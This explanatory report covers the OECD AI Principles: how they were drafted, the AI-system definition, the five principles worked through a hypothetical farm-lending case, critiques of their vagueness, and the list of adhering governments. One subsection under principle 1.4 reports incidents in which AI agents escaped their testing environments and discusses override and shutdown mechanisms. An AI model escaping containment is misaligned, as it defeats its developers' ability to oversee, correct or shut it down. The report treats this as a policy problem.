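# The OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence: what they require, who has adopted them, and whether they adapt to different regions

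## What are the OECD AI Principles, and what kind of text are they?

The OECD AI Principles are an international standard on how people should build, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income democracies, adopted them in May 2019. They were the first AI standard that governments agreed on.

The principles make up the body of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) ("the Recommendation"), a non-binding legal instrument of about five pages. Section 1 contains five principles for everyone involved in AI, and Section 2 contains five recommendations to governments. In a report on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) uses the name "OECD AI Principles" for all ten.

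### The OECD and its legal instruments

The OECD had 20 founding members in 1960 and now has 38. Twenty-six of them are in Europe and four in Latin America (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico); none is in Africa or South Asia. Member governments use the organisation to compare policies, look for answers to shared problems and agree on common standards, on subjects from trade and education to the environment. Their ambassadors sit on the Council, which directs the organisation's work. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are "key partners", which join policy discussions and take part in surveys without being members, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*.

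The legal scholar Salzman (2011), in *The OECD's Role in International Law*, describes the OECD's membership as broader than the European Union's but much more restrictive than the United Nations' or the World Trade Organization's. Salzman also calls the OECD's closed-door meetings an important alternative to a UN system that many regard as politicised and dominated by developing countries. Such a forum suits governments that want quick agreement with others like themselves, but it is a less obvious place to write rules for the whole world.

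Under Articles 5 and 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, the Council can adopt Decisions and Recommendations. Each member has one vote, and both require the mutual agreement of all members unless they unanimously agree otherwise for a special case. A Decision sets out specific rights and obligations and legally binds every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding, but the OECD expects that governments "will do their best" to carry it out.

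The Council also opened the AI Recommendation to countries outside the OECD. Any state that has formally accepted it, member or not, is called an Adherent. The European Union is also an Adherent.

Lawyers call commitments like the OECD AI Principles soft law. States make them to one another without legal force, and they work through reputation, peer review and imitation. For peer review, the OECD Council has instructed its Digital Policy Committee to report on how governments are implementing the Principles, first within five years of the latest revision and then at least every ten years. Countries that want to join the OECD face stronger pressure. The organisation's committees examine whether each candidate is willing and able to implement the relevant OECD instruments, so the Principles can affect the outcome of a membership bid.

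### How governments and experts drafted the text

The OECD's work on AI began with a Technology Foresight Forum in 2016 and a conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group, AIGO, to work out what AI principles should contain. The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. Three more meetings followed by February 2019. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted one and the AI ministry of the United Arab Emirates hosted another. The World Government Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD* confirms that the last took place at a yearly gathering in Dubai.

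The group produced a paper, which the OECD later published, with a shared account of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle. The digital policy committee drew on that paper to write a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it at the Council's meeting on 22 May, a year after the committee decided to form the group. In June the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

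The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group, which a Korean vice-minister chaired. Thirty-one came from 23 national delegations and two from the European Commission. Nine, including IBM and Microsoft staff, represented business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community through the OECD's advisory bodies. The other 13 were invited experts from organizations such as MIT, Harvard, OpenAI, DeepMind and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

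Twelve of the 23 national delegations were European, not counting Russia and Türkiye. Latin America, South-East Asia and the Arab world had one delegation each, from Mexico, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates respectively. No African country had a delegation, and neither did China or India. The OECD's delegations and advisory committees nominated experts, so the mix of countries largely follows OECD membership, although Russia, Singapore and the Emirates took part as non-members.

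No low-income country had a delegation in the group that worked out what the principles should cover, which matters for the claim that the text suits every region. But the count of seats is weak evidence about the content, because it doesn't show who argued for which phrase, and the draft itself came from the committee.

### The ten headings

The Council recommends the five principles in Section 1 to Adherents and also calls directly on companies, public bodies and individuals to apply them according to their roles. Section 2 is addressed only to governments. The table shortens the current headings. In documents from before 2024, the heading of 1.2 is "Human-centred values and fairness".

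| Section 1: principles for everyone with a part in AI | Section 2: recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, well-being and sustainable development | 2.1 Investment in AI research |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values (with fairness and privacy) | 2.2 An inclusive digital ecosystem for AI |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | 2.3 Policy and governance that enable AI and work across borders |
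| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | 2.4 Skills, and preparation for changes in the labour market |
| 1.5 Accountability | 2.5 International co-operation |

The Council describes the five principles as complementary and asks readers to consider them as a whole. On that reading, an Adherent cannot adopt safety and leave out human rights.

### What counts as an AI system, and who counts as an AI actor

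The OECD defines an "AI system" rather than "AI" because it considers a system more tangible for policymakers. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. These outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

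Whether a system counts as AI under this definition depends mostly on whether it "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply a nearly identical definition, the one in the EU's AI Act, to particular cases. An email spam filter counts as AI because its developers train it on messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and it uses the patterns it has learned to classify new ones. A database search for every customer who bought a certain product last month does not count, because the software only carries out a fixed instruction that a person wrote.

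The boundary between those two cases is unclear, and the OECD's *What is AI?*, a post on its AI policy site, says there is "no clear red line". The post treats Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system because its good moves came from reasoning about how the game might unfold. The European Commission, however, excludes from the definition a chess program of broadly the same design, which searches through possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions with a preset formula. The two institutions, both in Europe, therefore draw the line in different places despite using almost the same wording. Neither reading is binding, since the post does not represent the OECD's official view and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority.

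The other definitions are simpler. The AI system lifecycle covers planning and design, collecting data, building or adapting models, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. These phases often repeat and need not come in that order. AI actors are the people and organisations with an active role in any phase, including those who only deploy or operate a system that someone else built. Stakeholders are everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, directly or indirectly, so all AI actors are stakeholders too. For example, a bank that buys and runs credit-scoring software is an AI actor. A customer whose loan application the software scores is a stakeholder but not an actor, and so has none of the duties that principles 1.2 to 1.5 place on actors.

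*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD had never fixed the boundary between an AI system and the model inside it. The paper traced the OECD's account of an AI system back to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, but by 2024 it described a model as a core component that the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. The boundary matters when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it, because someone has to decide which company is responsible for a fault. The OECD deliberately kept liability out of its definition and left that decision to each jurisdiction, so the vagueness does little harm within the Recommendation. It becomes a practical problem when legislators borrow the definition and give model makers and system makers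 different duties.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The 2019 definition described a system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By 2023, this wording no longer fitted the systems in the news. The Council approved new wording on 8 November 2023, while a full review of the Recommendation was still under way, and the OECD explained each edit.

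The OECD replaced the phrase "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit" in its description of an AI system's objectives. A large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers, rather than having them programmed line by line. The change was not meant to relieve developers of responsibility. The OECD maintains that people can always trace even implicit objectives back to a human who began the system's development.

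The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video, although it regards content as a subset of the outputs already listed. The new phrase "infers, from the input it receives" emphasised the role of rules and data, whether people or machines supply them. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical" as the opposite of "virtual", because virtual environments are real in the sense that a system acts on them and receives input from them.

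The mention of adaptiveness has the largest practical consequence. Some systems keep changing after release, as a voice recogniser does when it adjusts to its user, so a safety check made at release may no longer hold. The OECD points out that it is much harder to give assurances for every future version of a system than to test one that stays the same.

The OECD also had a strategic motive, because the European Union and Japan were working on their own AI rules at the time and it wanted its definition to align with theirs. Sun and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the OECD revised its wording with the EU's draft law in mind, while the EU's final text moved towards the OECD's.

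The Council revised the rest of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, after the five-year review found it fit for purpose overall but in need of clearer wording, notably because of generative AI. The changes also responded to concerns that had grown since 2019, including disinformation, misuse, the safe shutdown of faulty systems, environmental sustainability and the spread of national AI rules that might not work together.

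### Three tests of regional adaptation

The Council invites all governments to adhere, including those that took no part in drafting the principles. The question of regional adaptation is whether the principles can work in such different settings, and it involves three separate tests.

A government must first be able to accept the principle. A one-party state might welcome robust and secure AI systems under 1.4 but refuse to endorse the "democratic values" in 1.2. The principle must then take on a definite local meaning and still forbid the same things. A country can decide for itself how lenders should prove that their software is fair, but rules that let them turn away an entire ethnic group would keep the word "fairness" while allowing what the principle forbids. Finally, people must be able to carry out the principle with the money, staff and institutions they have. Principle 1.3 is meant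 to secure the chance to challenge an automated refusal of benefits, but that chance is of little use where no office exists to hear the complaint.

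## What do the five principles ask of those who build and use AI?

The five principles fill little more than a page, and each describes what people "should" do. They contain no numbers, deadlines or penalties, so how much they demand depends on a few broad terms, such as "fairness", and on qualifying phrases, such as "appropriate to the context".

In a hypothetical case, a bank in an Adherent country wants to lend to small farmers, most of whom have no credit history because they have never had a bank loan. It buys scoring software from another company. With a farmer's permission, an app reads her phone records to see how often she calls and texts, how regularly she buys airtime and how much she keeps in her mobile money account. The software compares these habits with those of past borrowers and produces a score from 0 to 100. The bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. Its loan officers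 can overrule the score but rarely do. The bank and the software company are AI actors, while the farmers are stakeholders only.

### 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being

Principle 1.1 applies to all stakeholders, so in theory it covers the farmers as well as the bank. Stakeholders should "proactively engage in responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" in pursuit of good outcomes for people and the planet. The Council's examples include greater human capabilities, the inclusion of underrepresented groups, less inequality and the protection of nature. It introduces them with "such as", so nobody has to pursue them all. The principle has none of the qualifiers that loosen the other four, but it hardly needs them, because stakeholders only have to pursue good outcomes, not achieve them.

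In 2024 the Council added only the words "environmental sustainability" to the principle. The OECD's five-year review explains that the Council did so because training and running AI systems uses energy and water and causes greenhouse gas emissions. According to the review, readers should understand the principle as endorsing energy-efficient AI, although the principle doesn't mention energy.

Lending to farmers whom other banks ignore is the kind of inclusion that principle 1.1 describes. But the principle doesn't specify what interest rate the bank should charge, or whether it owes anything to farmers who get no score because they have no phone. The OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), a report for the G20 that explains each principle, warns that unequal access to technology could widen existing divides, and that unequal effects on vulnerable groups are a particular risk in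 low- and middle-income countries. It recommends public dialogue to define which outcomes count as beneficial. A bank could follow that advice by consulting farmers' co-operatives before buying the software, but it would not clearly be in breach if it consulted nobody. A regulator could set a target, such as a minimum share of loans for women, but the principle doesn't provide a figure.

### 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy

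Under Principle 1.2(a), AI actors should respect human rights, the rule of law, and values that are democratic and human-centred, in every phase of a system's life. The Council's list of what this covers begins with non-discrimination and equality. It also names freedom, dignity, privacy and data protection, individual autonomy, diversity, social justice, fairness and internationally recognised labour rights. To do this, under paragraph (b), AI actors should set up "mechanisms and safeguards", such as the capacity for human agency and oversight. These should be "appropriate to the context" and in line with the current state of the art.

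Those qualifiers appear only in (b). A company can choose safeguards to suit its circumstances, but nothing in (a) allows it to respect human rights only where that is feasible. The bank could argue that it is too small to employ a full-time review team, but its size would not excuse discrimination.

The 2019 heading was "Human-centred values and fairness". The OECD changed it to better reflect the text beneath it, and added privacy because governments ranked it among the main risks of generative AI. Privacy was already in the body of the principle, so the new heading changed the emphasis more than the content. The Council also moved non-discrimination and equality to the front of the list and replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The OECD's report for the G20 had explained human determination as a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision.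 Oversight is looser, since it can also mean a manager watching the system's overall results and stepping in when they look wrong.

Two other changes in 2024 added new content. The first says that AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. It responds to generative AI and has little to do with loan scores. The second matters more to the bank because it covers risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". The bank's marketing staff might use the scores to decide who gets offers of expensive insurance, which is outside the intended purpose. A local official might demand the call records to find out who has been calling an opposition party. A loan officer might misread a missing score as a zero. The bank should have safeguards against all of these, but it can choose what they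 are.

Under Principle 1.2, the bank may not turn farmers down because of their ethnic group, it must protect their phone records, and a person must be able to intervene in the scoring. The principle does not define how to measure fairness, which is more than a minor technical detail.

Suppose that 100 farmers from a valley and 100 from the hills apply for loans. Eighty of the valley farmers would repay, but only 50 of the hill farmers would, because drought ruins their harvests more often. If the software predicts perfectly, the bank lends to exactly the 80 valley farmers and 50 hill farmers who would repay. Some people would call this fair because the bank treats equally reliable borrowers alike. Others would object that it refuses half the hill farmers but only a fifth of the valley farmers, for reasons outside their control. To approve 65 from each group instead, the bank would have to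 refuse 15 valley farmers who would have repaid and lend to 15 hill farmers who would not.

Even a perfectly accurate credit score can't satisfy both ideas of fairness when repayment rates differ between groups. The principle includes the words "fairness", "equality", "non-discrimination" and "social justice" but doesn't specify which measure follows from them, so the bank will choose one if the regulator doesn't.

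### 1.3 Transparency and explainability

AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure". They should also provide "meaningful information", "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art", for four purposes. The table compares the OECD's 2019 and current wording in shortened form.

| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) General understanding of AI systems | No further detail | Adds the systems' capabilities and limitations | Publish what the score can and cannot predict |
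| (ii) Awareness of interacting with AI | Includes the workplace | Unchanged | Tell applicants that software scores them |
| (iii) Understanding a result | Enable affected people to understand the outcome | "Where feasible and useful", give plain information on data sources, factors, processes and/or logic | Explain what lowered a farmer's score |
| (iv) Challenging a result | Enable a challenge based on plain information about the factors and logic | Give information that enables a challenge | Give a refused farmer enough to contest the score |

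The most important change concerns the plain information about how an AI system reached its decision. In 2019 this information was part of item (iv), so a farmer who had been refused was supposed to receive it as the basis for her complaint. In 2024 the Council moved it to item (iii), extended it to cover sources of data, and qualified it with "where feasible and useful". The review had asked only for clarification of what information AI actors should give and to whom.

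If the software combines thousands of details from a phone, the bank could use the new qualifier, "where feasible and useful", to avoid giving a plain account of its reasoning. But the Council did not attach that qualifier to item (iv), so even a bank that can't explain its model should give a refused farmer information she can use to dispute the result. The bank could show her the data, for example. She might then point out that she shares the phone with her brother, or that she changed her number in March and the app found only six weeks of records.

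The Council also replaced "outcome" with "output". In the bank's case, the output is the score, and the outcome may be that the farmer goes a season without fertiliser. The bank would still have a weak argument for explaining only the score and not the refusal if its officers almost always follow the score. The definition of an AI system also counts decisions among the system's outputs.

The OECD's report for the G20 describes what such information might look like. Transparency generally does not require companies to disclose source code or private datasets, which may be trade secrets and which most people could not use. A company should disclose more when the interaction is more important. An explanation might give the main factors in a decision, the factor that tipped it, or the reason two similar-looking cases ended differently. For example, the bank could tell a farmer that her neighbour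 has a similar income but scored higher because he has kept money in his mobile account all year.

According to the same report, explanations have drawbacks. Designers may have to reduce the number of variables in a model so that people can follow how it works, which can make it less accurate. Explanations can also threaten privacy or security, and the expense burdens small companies most. The principle doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender should give up to make its model easier to understand.

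### 1.4 Robustness, security and safety

Under principle 1.4, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe" and mechanisms "should be in place", but its first sentence does not name a person or company responsible. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for all the other principles, so the duty falls on both the bank and the software company. The Council does not specify how much falls on each.

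Under paragraph (a), systems should work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and "other adverse conditions", without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". The 2019 version mentioned only safety risk. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site, describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. It refers to existing law, such as consumer protection, for the meaning of "unreasonable" and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI.

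Suppose a flood cuts off the phone network in one district for ten days. The software treats the silence from farmers' phones as a sign that they are unreliable borrowers, and scores drop across the district just when people need money to replant. In a region where floods are common, the bank should have foreseen this, so the system is not robust, whatever the exact meaning of "unreasonable".

Paragraph (b), added in 2024, says that if AI systems risk causing "undue harm" or "exhibit undesired behaviour", people should have mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission them. The OECD linked the addition to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The paragraph is also useful in more ordinary cases. Staff at the bank, for example, should be able to switch off the score in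 the flooded district and assess farmers another way. To do this "safely", the bank needs to keep people who can judge a farm by visiting it, because without them switching off the software would end lending altogether.

Paragraph (c), also new, calls for mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information "where technically feasible" and with respect for freedom of expression. Like the passage on disinformation in 1.2, it matters far more to a company that generates text or video than to a lender.

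#### AI agents that left their test environments

Principle 1.4 faced a harder test in 2026. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post by three guest authors, refers to recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Agents are AI systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

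Principle 1.4 applies to an AI system's entire lifecycle, including testing. An agent that leaves the environment its developers set for it is showing "undesired behaviour" on any ordinary reading, and paragraph (b) does not also require proof of harm. The developer should therefore be able to override the agent, even after it has left that environment, and to repair it or retire it safely. Under Principle 1.5, the developer should also have the records to reconstruct what happened and answer questions about it.

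The principle doesn't specify how fast the override must work, whether the company should suspend other tests, or whom it should inform. It doesn't require the company to report an incident to a government. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves those decisions to the company unless national law sets the requirements.

The demand to avoid "unreasonable" risks is even harder to apply in such cases. Whether a risk is reasonable usually depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The post argues that for many emerging AI risks nobody can estimate these with confidence, partly because a system's behaviour in controlled tests doesn't always predict what it does after release. It advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and keep the capacity to adapt. Paragraph (b) fits that advice better than paragraph (a), since a company can build an override without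 first agreeing with anyone on how likely the harm is.

### 1.5 Accountability

In 2019 this principle was a single sentence, which is now paragraph (a). Under it, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of art". In 2024 the Council moved two paragraphs, on traceability and risk management, here from principle 1.4. The OECD had concluded that both apply to all the principles and to every phase of the lifecycle, not only to safety.

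The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes accountability from liability and responsibility. Liability generally means adverse legal consequences. Responsibility can be moral or legal, and can refer to the causal link between an actor and a result. Accountability is the expectation that organisations will make sure their systems work properly and show this through their conduct, for example by documenting important decisions or allowing audits "where justified". If something goes wrong, they should also act to get a better result next time. A farmer who loses a harvest because of a faulty score can't claim compensation under Principle 1.5 and would need to rely on national law.

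Traceability, in paragraph (b), means keeping records about data, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outputs later and respond to inquiries. The OECD explains that the records should describe the data, including where they came from and how they were cleaned, but need not contain the data themselves. If a farmer complains a year after the bank turned her down, the bank should be able to find out which version of the software scored her, what kinds of phone records it used, and who set the pass mark at 60. It need not keep her call log for that year, and doing so would be hard to reconcile with her privacy. The principle sets no retention period.

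Under paragraph (c), AI actors should continually apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase" of the lifecycle, according to their roles, the context and "their ability to act". The bank can't retrain the software, but it can refuse to buy a product without documentation, and it can check each season whether the score still predicts repayment. The software company can correct the model but may never see how loan officers use it. The 2024 text therefore adds a call for co-operation between AI actors, suppliers, users and other stakeholders. It does not specify whether the bank or the software company must act if each holds the other responsible.

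The list of risks changed too. In 2019 it contained privacy, digital security, safety and bias. It now refers to "harmful bias" and adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property rights. The OECD explained that it meant only bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. A credit score has to separate people who are likely to repay from people who are not, so a ban on every systematic difference would make scoring impossible. But someone still has to decide whether the gap in approvals between the valley and hill farmers is harmful or merely accurate.

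In 2024 the OECD also added "responsible business conduct", its term for its existing standards on how companies should deal with the harm they cause or contribute to. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), written mainly for multinational enterprises, explains this in more detail. It applies the OECD's six steps of due diligence to AI. A company builds responsible conduct into its policies, identifies harm, prevents or reduces it, checks the results, reports on them and helps to put right any damage. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, was disappointed that the final text did not identify AI's many human and environmental risks, but welcomed the practical actions for each step. A software company that sells credit scores in several countries would learn more about procedure from this guidance than from principle 1.5, but it would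 still have to work out many of the risks to farmers for itself.

Moving traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to 1.5 also affects anyone who uses the principles to compare countries. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had sorted the requirements in national AI rules under the five principles. The rules had not changed, but when they re-sorted the requirements to match the new text, accountability's share rose to 32 percent because AI rules contain many provisions on risk. The OECD's web page on 1.4 still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep AI systems robust, secure and safe.

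### When two principles conflict

Suppose the bank follows principle 1.3 and tells farmers exactly how the score works. They learn that sending more texts raises it, so they do. The score then no longer separates reliable borrowers from others, the bank makes bad loans, and the system is less robust than principle 1.4 requires. If the bank keeps the formula secret to prevent this, farmers can't understand or challenge their scores.

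Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the problem in Kenya with 1,557 people. Their smartphone app recorded how people used their phones and paid them rewards, imitating the phone-based loans that have spread through poorer countries. They first offered participants money to change particular habits, to find out how hard each one was to fake. People could increase outgoing calls and texts more easily than incoming ones. Simple measures, such as average call length, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as the variation in call length.

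The researchers then paid participants if the app classified them as a certain type of person, such as a high earner, and told some participants more about the formula than others. When participants knew the formula, predictions became 23 percent worse on average with standard methods, compared with about 8 percent worse with a method that gave less weight to habits that are easy to fake. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, which the team has since reworked as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

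The percentages show that the conflict is real and that its size depends partly on how engineers design the system. They do not forecast the bank's losses, because the experiment rewarded people for seeming rich or intelligent and involved no real loans. People who respond to a published formula are also not always cheating. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which a larger loan limit was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts. A farmer who saves more to raise her score may really become a safer borrower.

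The Recommendation does not rank the principles and calls for considering them as a whole. The bank therefore can't cite security as a reason to tell farmers nothing, but it doesn't have to publish a formula that anyone could exploit. It has several defensible options between those limits. It could name the main factors but not their weights, or explain individual refusals without publishing the general rule. It could also pay for a scoring method that still works once disclosed and accept a small loss of accuracy. The qualifier "appropriate to the context" allows any of these, and two regulators could reasonably require different ones.

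### The objection that the principles are too vague

Critics argue that principles of this kind are too open-ended to guide anyone. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, criticised AI ethics statements in general, at a time when at least 84 initiatives had published one. He argued that drafters who want agreement across many industries and interests have to use abstract words like "fair" and "dignity", which are "not specific enough to be action-guiding".

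Philosophers call such words essentially contested concepts because people can sincerely and rationally hold conflicting views of what they mean. Agreement on the word can therefore hide disagreement about what to do. Mittelstadt adds that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules derived from it. The bank, the regulator and the farmers may all endorse fairness, but someone still has to turn it into a norm, such as equal approval rates, and then into a technical requirement, such as a gap of no more than five percentage points between districts. Each step needs its own justification, and there is no universally accepted ranking of competing norms.

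Medicine also relies on a few broad principles, which have had considerable influence there. According to Mittelstadt, they work because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient legal duties. Their profession has a long history and detailed norms. It also has tested methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish its members. An engineer at the scoring company has no equivalent of a patient, her employer's main duty is to its shareholders, and she has no professional licence that could be revoked.

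Mittelstadt supports this with evidence on professional codes. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Another study found that the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions.

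The evidence on codes applies only partly to the Recommendation. Like a code, it has no sanctions, so a bank probably wouldn't change its lending merely because the text exists. But it is also a commitment between governments, which can pass laws and fund regulators. Mittelstadt himself wrote that the principles-based approach could count as a success if AI ethics produced a regulatory framework with clear duties towards the people affected.

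The usual reply is that the breadth is deliberate. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the 2024 update, argues that every country has its own culture and economy, and that a non-binding text lets governments adapt the principles to local conditions at a pace they can manage. More detailed principles would be harder to adapt. If Principle 1.3 required a written list of reasons for every refused loan, it would suit some legal systems but clash with others, and many governments might not have signed. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* found that governments share the concerns behind that principle but address them with different legal requirements. Mittelstadt concedes part of the point, writing that ambiguity at best allows people to specify requirements in a way that suits the context.

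In its post, the OECD also claims that terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" are clearer than "ethics", which it considers subjective because values differ between cultures. This part of the reply is weak because "fairness" is one of Mittelstadt's examples of a contested concept, and the dispute over the valley and hill farmers shows why it is contested.

Others defend broad principles as a starting point for more detailed work. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, found a large gap between principles and practice but argued that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges the criticism that principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes that companies use their declared principles to guide internal audits. Before a company launches a system,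 its auditors would look for ways the system could fail to meet each principle. In the flood example, the bank's auditors could take the word "robust", ask what might break the score, and test it on records from a week when the network was down.

The objection is much stronger against some clauses than others. An inspector visiting the bank could check whether applicants know that software scores them, whether staff can switch the score off, and whether the bank has records of how it chose the pass mark. These checks follow from principles 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 with little interpretation, and the answers would be fairly clear. But the inspector could not establish from the Recommendation alone whether the gap between valley and hill farmers is unfair, whether a risk is unreasonable, or whether the bank has done enough for inclusive growth.

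For those questions, the reply about flexibility holds only if somebody supplies the missing detail. A regulator might do so after hearing from lenders and farmers, and two countries could then reach different but equally serious answers. If no regulator does, the bank must, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Mittelstadt's warning that developers will interpret contested concepts "as they see fit" applies most directly there.

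## Which governments have adopted the principles, and what did they commit to?

At least 47 states and the European Union have formally adopted the Recommendation. They include all 38 OECD members and nine other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Ukraine. These governments have committed to promoting the five principles and carrying out the five recommendations, but face no penalty if they don't. China, India and Russia have not adopted the Recommendation, although they welcomed a version of it through the G20.

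### The count since 2019

The Recommendation began with 42 Adherents. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists them as the OECD's 36 members at the time and six partner countries. Two of those partners, Colombia and Costa Rica, have since joined the OECD.

| Date | OECD members | Non-member states | European Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
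| May 2019 | 36 | 6 (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru, Romania) | Not counted | 42 |
| December 2023 | 38 | 8 (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore, Ukraine) | Not counted | 46 |
| May 2024 | 38 | The same 8 | Counted | 47 |
| June 2025 | 38 | At least 9, with Saudi Arabia | Counted | At least 48 |

In January 2026 the OECD's overview of the principles still gave the total as 47, the figure from before Saudi Arabia joined.

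Sources also disagree about whether Uruguay has adopted the principles. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) includes it among the non-member Adherents. Uruguay is not among the eight non-members that the OECD's five-year review lists as Adherents in December 2023, but it may have joined later. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts Saudi Arabia among ten non-member states that have adopted the text. The eight from 2023 and Saudi Arabia make nine, so the tenth could be Uruguay, or the newspaper may have counted the EU as a state.

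Uruguay's national contact point has added the country's AI strategy to the OECD (2025) policy database, but this doesn't show whether Uruguay has adhered to the principles, since countries that have not adhered also report their policies there. Firm evidence supports a total of 48 adherents, or 49 if Uruguay has joined.

### Regions, incomes and large absences

The next table covers the 47 states and leaves out the EU and Uruguay.

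| Region | Adherent states | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 26 OECD members, Malta, Romania, Ukraine | 29 |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru | 7 |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Singapore | 5 |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | 3 |
| Canada and the United States | Both | 2 |
| Africa | Egypt | 1 |

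Thirty-nine of these states are high-income under the World Bank's July 2025 classification. Seven are upper-middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Türkiye and Ukraine. Egypt is the only lower-middle-income country, and none are low-income.

About a quarter of the world's people live in adherent states. Of the ten most populous countries, only the United States and Brazil have adhered. The others are India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia. No country in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa has adhered, and Singapore is the only adherent in South-East Asia.

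Governments that have not adopted the principles may still be working on AI policy. Okolo and Raji found that 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and Egypt was the only Adherent among them.

Participation in the 2018–19 expert group also did not reliably predict which governments adhered later. Russia and the United Arab Emirates had delegations in the group but are not confirmed Adherents, while six Latin American countries and Egypt adopted the text without having had a delegation.

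The list of adherents gives partial evidence on the first test of regional adaptation, whether governments can accept the principles. Governments in Latin America, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have accepted a text drafted mostly by European and other rich countries. No low-income country has adhered, so the list provides no such evidence for them. Their absence does not show that they object to the principles, since they may instead have few officials to spare or see little to gain.

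### How a government adheres, and what follows

Any government may adhere to the Recommendation, and a non-member does so by formally telling the OECD that it accepts the text. The Recommendation sets no entry criteria and has no provision for reservations. Because it isn't a treaty, it doesn't require parliaments to ratify it.

Saudi Arabia, represented by its data and AI authority, formalised an existing relationship with the OECD when it adhered to the principles. According to Saudi Gazette, the country had already launched an Arabic-language observatory on responsible AI with the OECD, and the authority had issued guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes.

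An Adherent should promote and implement the five principles and carry out the five recommendations in its own policies, "with special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises". In the farm-lending example, the government would be expected to encourage the bank to explain its scores, but the bank could legally refuse unless the country had passed a law requiring it to explain them.

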